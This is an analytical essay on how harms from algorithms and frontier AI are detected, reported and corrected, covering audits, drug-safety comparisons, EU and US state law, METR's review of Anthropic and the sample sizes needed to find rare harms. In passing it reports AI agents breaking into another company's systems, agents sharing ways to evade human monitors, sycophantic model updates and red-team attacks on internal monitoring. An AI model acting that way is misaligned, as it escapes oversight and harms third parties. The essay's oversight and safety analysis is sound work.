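A larger collection of cases could in principle give a more representative detection time, but Bandy's review of 62 audits is a better guide to where auditors had looked than to how long harms had lasted before they looked. Of those audits, 25 examined search engines, 12 examined advertising and eight examined recommendations. Few examined TikTok, LinkedIn or small start-ups, and most concerned North America.

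Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected a larger set of 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022. They searched mainly computing conferences and left out general journals such as *Science*, which published the hospital study. They also note that outside auditors choose their own targets, based on the concerns of the people they serve. A sample of published audits therefore provides little information about systems that nobody had reason to suspect.

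Johnson and colleagues come closer to measuring delay. For each of their 40 campaigns against an algorithm, they recorded the month and year of the main events. They published detailed timelines for three of them:

- Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, opened in February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which it gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, and the association announced its closure two days later.
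- Pittsburgh began its predictive policing experiment in February 2017, and the public learned of it 20 months later from a research paper. The city said in June 2020 that the experiment had ended, and banned the practice that September.
- Jordan launched Takaful, its programme for allocating cash assistance, in May 2019. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023, 49 months after the launch. Jordan was still using the algorithm when Johnson and colleagues wrote their paper.

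These intervals start at launch, so they are upper limits on the detection delay. They fit a pattern in the wider collection, in which consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of launch.

How quickly harms are detected may depend more on whether the people affected know about the algorithm than on whether the system is a consumer product. British exam boards used an algorithm to set students' grades in 2020 and withdrew the results within a week, after protests. The students all received their grades at once and knew how the boards had produced them, although they were not customers who could switch to another service.

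The 40 campaigns are not a random sample. Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because there was enough public material to build a timeline, which favours harms that attracted attention. Their collection also includes only algorithms that somebody had already criticised.

Incident databases cover many more cases, and Allmendinger and colleagues used them to calculate their median of 117 days. However, the date recorded for an incident may only be the date of a news story.

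Calculating a detection delay from the dates in an incident record can give a misleading result, as the Grok case shows. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* dates the harm from 29 December 2025 to 9 January 2026, and the date in its web address is 23 January. The delay calculated from those dates would be 25 days. But the first press report had appeared on 6 May 2025, so the harm was already at least 237 days old on 29 December.

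The entry's AI-generated summary also describes about three million images as nonconsensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the source of that figure, had not examined consent. Combining thousands of such entries would give a researcher a large sample but would not correct errors of this kind.

Better records would have separate fields for onset, first signal and documented detection, with a source for each. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), based on a survey of 152 people in or near the auditing field, recommends standardised reporting of harm incidents. If those reports included the three dates, researchers could calculate delays without reconstructing each case from news stories, though they would still need to correct for truncation.

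### The time to discover drug risks

Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators have tracked their side effects for decades. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every prescription medicine that any country had withdrawn for safety reasons since 1950. They measured the time from launch to the first published report of the side effect, and from that report to the first withdrawal.

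| Interval | All 462 drugs, median | Drugs launched after 1960, median |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two medians do not add up to the third because each comes from a different ranking of the drugs. The middle half of first reports came between 2 and 20 years after launch, so many were far from the median.

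Newer drugs had shorter intervals between launch and first report. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this largely to better monitoring, but truncation must explain part of it. Their search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if some country withdrew it within about ten years, while one launched in 1955 had almost 60 years to qualify.

The interval between the first report and withdrawal did not fall consistently among drugs launched after 1960, although truncation should have shortened it too. Drugs whose side effects were discovered quickly were not withdrawn any faster after the first report, which suggests that faster detection does not necessarily lead to faster correction.

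*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, avoids the problem of looking only at withdrawals by following all 560 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2019. It tested whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers to monitor drugs had led to earlier action. It counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public safety notices.

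The FDA had acted on 130 of the drugs by the end of 2024. After allowing for differences between the drugs, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large improvement. Among the 91 drugs that prompted action within five years of approval, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Every drug in the study was followed for at least five years, so shorter follow-up of newer drugs cannot explain that fall. But this comparison leaves out drugs that prompted action later or not at all, and the law may not have caused the change.

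Required safety studies might help detect harms. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies had to include safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may make harms easier to find. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses when a drug already looked risky, which would produce the same pattern.

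The comparison with AI is loose. The drug studies measure from launch or approval, and two of them measure until a regulator acts, so their intervals include time spent deciding what to do as well as time spent detecting the harm. Researchers can also combine reports on a drug from different years and countries because the substance stays the same. But a company can update a chatbot several times a year, so reports from January and June may concern different behaviour. Outsiders also usually lack the exposure figures that drug regulators can use.

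Other differences could make AI harms easier to detect. Cancer caused by a drug may take years to develop, and cancer risk was a reason for 61 of the 462 withdrawals. Grok's account, by contrast, posted millions of images in nine days. The drug figures therefore can't be used to predict how long AI harms will take to detect, but they do show that serious harms can take years to detect even where official monitoring and legal powers have existed for decades.

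### From detection to correction

Outsiders can document a harm without stopping it. In the main table, the fix came 31 months after documented detection for Robodebt and about 29 months after for Facebook's housing adverts. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew GPT-4o's flattering update before publishing its explanation.

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their audit, called Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include both sexes and a wide range of skin tones. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++ on 19 December 2017 and published them the following February.

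IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Product | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
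| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The named companies improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had gaps in 2018 about as large as the named companies' had been a year earlier. This is good evidence that publicity helped, but not proof, because the named companies may already have been working on new versions. Amazon and Kairos may also have improved, since nobody had tested them in 2017. Naming several competitors at once could have added pressure, because a company that did nothing would look worse than its rivals.

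A second outside test was worthwhile because it measured an error rate of 17% for women with darker skin, whereas IBM had reported 3.5% on its own copy of the test. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer it gave for a face it detected.

The improvement also applied to only one task. The US government later found racial differences in software for another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. After improving their products, IBM eventually stopped making facial recognition software and Microsoft announced it would retire its feature for guessing gender, according to Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

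Such results are not typical. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to accountability, such as a product change, a recall or a new rule. Johnson and colleagues found that owners tended to act faster when criticism was highly visible. Oregon's child welfare agency had been testing a risk-scoring tool for four years when it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story about similar tools. Zoom did not respond to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked poorly for people with darker skin until one complaint spread widely on Twitter. But journalists tend to cover the worst failures, so the seriousness of a harm may explain part of the link between publicity and action.

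Withdrawing a system does not undo its earlier decisions. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not review those decisions. Idaho restored the home care budgets that its algorithm had cut, and Britain replaced the exam grades. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care its software had reduced, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

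## Monitoring frontier AI from outside

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders can use all the older methods on these products, but much of the harm happens in private conversations, where several of those methods work poorly.

| Method | What outsiders can learn about a frontier AI product | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
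| Test accounts | How the public version answers conversations that testers invent | What real users type, and how often a fault affects them |
| Donated records | How real conversations developed over months | People who do not donate, including anyone hiding misuse |
| Scraping | What a model or its users post in public | Private conversations |
| Complaints | Harm that users or their relatives recognise | Harm that users do not recognise or attribute to something else |
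| Leaks and court documents | What the company knew and decided | Harm that the company never studied |
| Public-records requests | How a government agency uses a model | Private use, and most of the company's own files |
| Access under the DSA | In principle, the company's records of what happened in the EU | For ChatGPT, all non-public data until the duty to share it begins in January 2027 |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

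On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category that had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the DSA's threshold. Companies count their own users, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the Commission publishes the figures without endorsing their counting methods.

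Lawyers had disagreed about whether a chatbot could be a search engine under the DSA, which defines one as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that a written answer is one such format. The Commission also treated ChatGPT as a search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million search users by October 2025, so ChatGPT was far above the threshold for at least ten months before the designation.

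OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess systemic risks every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms because AI products change so quickly. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

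It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, including many in which people seek comfort or advice. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. OpenAI could use that precedent to argue that ordinary chat falls outside the rules.

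The opposing argument rests on Article 34(1) of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a related system. Chat and search are also hard to separate in practice, because ChatGPT may search the web once during an hour-long conversation about suicidal thoughts. The DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to minors and to mental well-being, which would make little sense for ChatGPT if regulators could look only at its search results.

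This argument seems the better one, but nobody has tested it. Verfassungsblog puts the usual length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened one in January 2027, it might not finish until the second half of 2028 or early 2029.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Researchers will gain little from the right to public data under Article 40(12), since few ChatGPT conversations are public. Article 40(4) could give them much more. A team studying how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users in the EU might ask for:

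- the number of users and conversations that OpenAI's software flagged each week, by model version and age group;
- the definitions the software uses and its measured error rates;
- the results of A/B tests that compared replies to distressed users;
- the dates of changes to the model, its standing instructions and its safeguards;
- random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, without names or other identifiers, to read on a secure system.

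Only the last item contains anyone's words. The other items would fill most of the gaps in OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users were in crisis.

The conversations themselves would be harder to obtain. They contain health information about people who never agreed to take part, and removing names does not disguise someone who has described her job, town and illness. The researchers would have to show why counts were not enough. One good reason is that they can find what the software misses only by reading conversations it did not flag. But if one in every 10,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed case, they would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

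A team that applied in early January 2027 could expect a decision around the end of April at the earliest, and a dispute with OpenAI could last until September. The record so far suggests that many teams will wait longer or give up. PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

### Laws that make companies report incidents

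Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report the most serious incidents to the government, whether or not outsiders have detected them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
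| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so it does not have to report a harm it has not noticed.

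The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. In California, such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

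Most of the harms that outsiders found in AI products would not have met this definition. The table shows how California's rules would have applied to earlier cases.

| Case | Report required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | OpenAI had not lost control of the model, and no known harm approached the catastrophic threshold |
| Grok's sexualised images | No | The harm was of a kind the law does not cover |
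| Adam Raine's death | Probably not | It was one death, and a harmful reply is not clearly a loss of control |
| Delusions among chatbot users | Probably not | The cases were separate and did not form a single incident |
| Hacking of about 30 organisations with Claude | Probably not | No known damage came near $1 billion |
| OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face | Possibly | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt, so the answer depends on the rule about deception |
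| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Possibly | The agents shared ways to avoid human monitors |

Illinois's law might cover the two agent cases more clearly. According to MS Law Group, its triggers include loss of control and any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to warn anyone about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because a user's description of violence is not a critical safety incident. The laws don't cover systems such as Robodebt and COMPAS at all.

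A report to the government may also never reach the public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. Illinois will publish combined figures but leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This secrecy encourages frank reports and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also means outsiders could keep investigating an incident that officials have known about for months. Both states are also setting up a channel for the public to report incidents, which could have helped the people who came across the German wiki.

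The whistleblower rules use the same narrow definitions. California protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The Meta employees who objected to romantic chatbots portraying minors would have had to rely on more general employment law. New York's Act has no whistleblower clause, though the state's labour law protects employees who disclose a substantial danger to public safety.

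Illinois's audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Auditors will have few settled standards to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and that there is no agreed method for measuring the risk. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own safety plan without learning whether the plan worked.

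### Models that only the company uses

AI companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. While a model is internal, outsiders cannot open an account on it or ask its users to donate records. Its output does not appear on a public page unless something goes wrong, and the DSA's access rights apply to services offered to the public. Outsiders learn of a harm mainly through a leak, a report by the company, or being harmed themselves, as Hugging Face was when a research model at OpenAI broke into its systems.

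Released models alone can also give a false picture of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace, but that this reading no longer fitted the data once its internal models were included. The date when most employees gain access to a model would be more informative than its launch date, but companies do not routinely publish it.

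California requires developers to send the state a summary every three months of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The summaries are confidential. Illinois requires large developers to also cover internal use in the safety plans they publish, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

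### METR's access to Anthropic

Companies can also let an independent organisation examine their internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and included around 15 interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR's staff had insiders' access during this period and could still publish their conclusions.

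METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

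METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

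METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not the performance of current ones.

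METR had disagreed with the company before. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

### What Anthropic removed, and whether METR is independent

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, measures of intermediate steps in the research, details of what was holding the research back, and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers can check the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the rest.

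Anthropic's reason for the removals was that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check and defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping such details secret is in the public interest. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell from the published version why Anthropic made each removal.

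Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued for publishing more of the evidence before the assessment came out. She said rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could contribute, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly. She accepts that some material has to be removed. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government body. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the evidence.

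Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Some events during the assessment support this argument. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. METR also warned that criticising the removals could affect its future access to companies.

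Even so, METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation did not stop it from publishing findings that were less comfortable for the company than Anthropic's own report. The arrangement provides useful evidence but only weak control. A regulator could insist on the check that Anthropic dropped.

Anthropic had already widened METR's access before the assessment came out. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR "employee-like access" and was working with other evaluators. It argued that evaluators could draw on information too sensitive to publish.

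METR has also tested whether companies would notice their own agents misbehaving. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one of its staff worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. If a company's monitoring fails, even its own staff may not learn of an incident, so no reporting deadline starts.

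### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

Most people who find a fault in a chatbot have no contract with the company that makes it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a reporting system for them in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, drawing on the way security researchers report software bugs. The finder would fill in a standard report, the company would run a programme that accepts reports on all kinds of flaws, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models may share the fault.

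A useful report would name the model version and date, include the whole conversation, and state how often the fault occurs. Frequency matters because a chatbot's replies vary. A count of 12 harmful answers in 100 attempts is better evidence than one screenshot, and the company can use it later to check whether a fix has worked.

Companies worry that publishing a flaw will show attackers how to exploit it. Software researchers therefore tell the company first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. This works less well for harms that need no attacker. If a chatbot is encouraging vulnerable people to stop taking medicine, waiting 90 days to publish protects the company more than the users. A sensible rule would let the finder warn the public immediately while withholding any details that would help someone misuse the model. Companies may also receive thousands of poor reports, which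 the standard form should make easier to sort.

Testers also risk legal action and the loss of their accounts, because companies' terms often ban attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which many tests involve. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these testers' accounts for the research, and to let an independent body such as a university vouch for them. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

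Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, so criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. It covers testers who report the flaw, avoid harming real users and do not keep those users' data, but not testers who sell the method. Companies would still struggle to tell researchers from criminals during a test, which is the main argument for approving some testers in advance. But companies could use advance approval to shut out their critics, so someone else would have to grant it.

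A company's promise cannot protect anyone from prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether testing for bias or harmful advice counts as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Some tests are illegal even if the company permits them. Anyone who tested whether Grok would produce sexual images of children risked committing a crime if it did. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests.

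### Analysing conversations without reading them

Companies already study private conversations with methods meant to protect users' privacy. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one, called Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information, so analysts see topics and totals. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

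Outsiders could use the same approach if a company let them choose the questions. A researcher would submit a definition of a harm and a program that counts it, the company would run the program on its own computers, and the researcher would receive only the totals. OpenAI has already done part of this. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues matched users to employment records inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

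Minimum group sizes can hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, about ten in a million will contain it, and a system that hides any group smaller than 100 will hide them all. The alternative is to release every count after adding random noise. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If each user can change the count by at most one, and ε is 1, the released count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. A true count of ten would usually appear as a number from 7 to 13, which is still enough to reveal the problem. But each further question about the same people weakens their privacy protection, so researchers could ask only a limited number.

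Security is a reasonable concern, because every extra copy of sensitive data gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Running a researcher's query where the data is already stored avoids making a copy. Companies may also argue that the totals reveal trade secrets, such as how many people use a new feature. Researchers can usually address this by publishing rates without the number of users.

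It is harder to be sure that the company ran the program on all the data. Facebook once gave academics figures that left out about half its American users, and nobody noticed for 19 months. Outsiders could use test accounts to check for missing data. If testers hold 1,000 conversations containing a phrase they have agreed on, and the company later analyses a random 1% of its logs, the sample should include about ten of those conversations. Finding none would be strong evidence that some data was missing. The company must not know the phrase in advance, or it could deliberately include those conversations.

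### Finding a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

A worked example shows how much the source of the conversations matters. Suppose that a chatbot update begins causing a harm in one conversation in 100,000, and that:

- the service handles 100 million conversations a day, so the harm occurs 1,000 times a day;
- every conversation carries the same independent risk, and anyone who reads a harmful one recognises it at once;
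- outside testers run 1,000 complete conversations a day that resemble real use;
- a panel of 2,000 typical users has already agreed to donate, and each member has five conversations a day and shares them daily;
- the company can draw 300,000 conversations at random from the first day's logs.

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about 300,000 conversations.

| Source | Conversations a day | Days needed | Harmful conversations by then |
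|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Donor panel | 10,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Company logs | 300,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The logs are fastest only for someone who already has access. Researchers who had to apply under Article 40(4) would wait at least 16 weeks, during which the harm would occur about 112,000 times. Researchers with an existing donor panel would detect the harm almost three months sooner, but if they had to recruit a panel first, they would probably lose that lead.

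The donor panel does much worse if the harm is concentrated in a few people, as delusions are. Suppose it affects one user in 10,000 and occurs in a tenth of that person's conversations. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but the chance that a panel of 2,000 includes anyone affected is only 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or 18%. Waiting longer does not help, because the same people keep donating. The panel would need about 30,000 members for a 95% chance. A random sample of logs avoids this problem if each conversation comes from a different user.

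Testers can find a harm much faster than the table suggests if they know where to look. If the harm occurs only in the 1% of conversations in which someone is in a mental health crisis, its rate in those conversations is one in 1,000. Testers who imitated such users convincingly would need about 3,000 conversations, or three days. Those who never imitated a person in crisis would find nothing, and the idea of imitating one would usually come from a complaint or a donated log.

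Recognising the harm also takes time. Suppose software labels the 300,000 conversations, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 300 harmless conversations and, on average, 2.7 harmful ones. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 50 hours to find the harmful ones, wherever the conversations came from.

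Measuring the rate takes much more data. To estimate it to within about a fifth, researchers need around 100 cases, which would take 10 million conversations to find. The company could draw that many conversations from a tenth of one day's logs. The donor panel would need 1,000 days and the testers 27 years.
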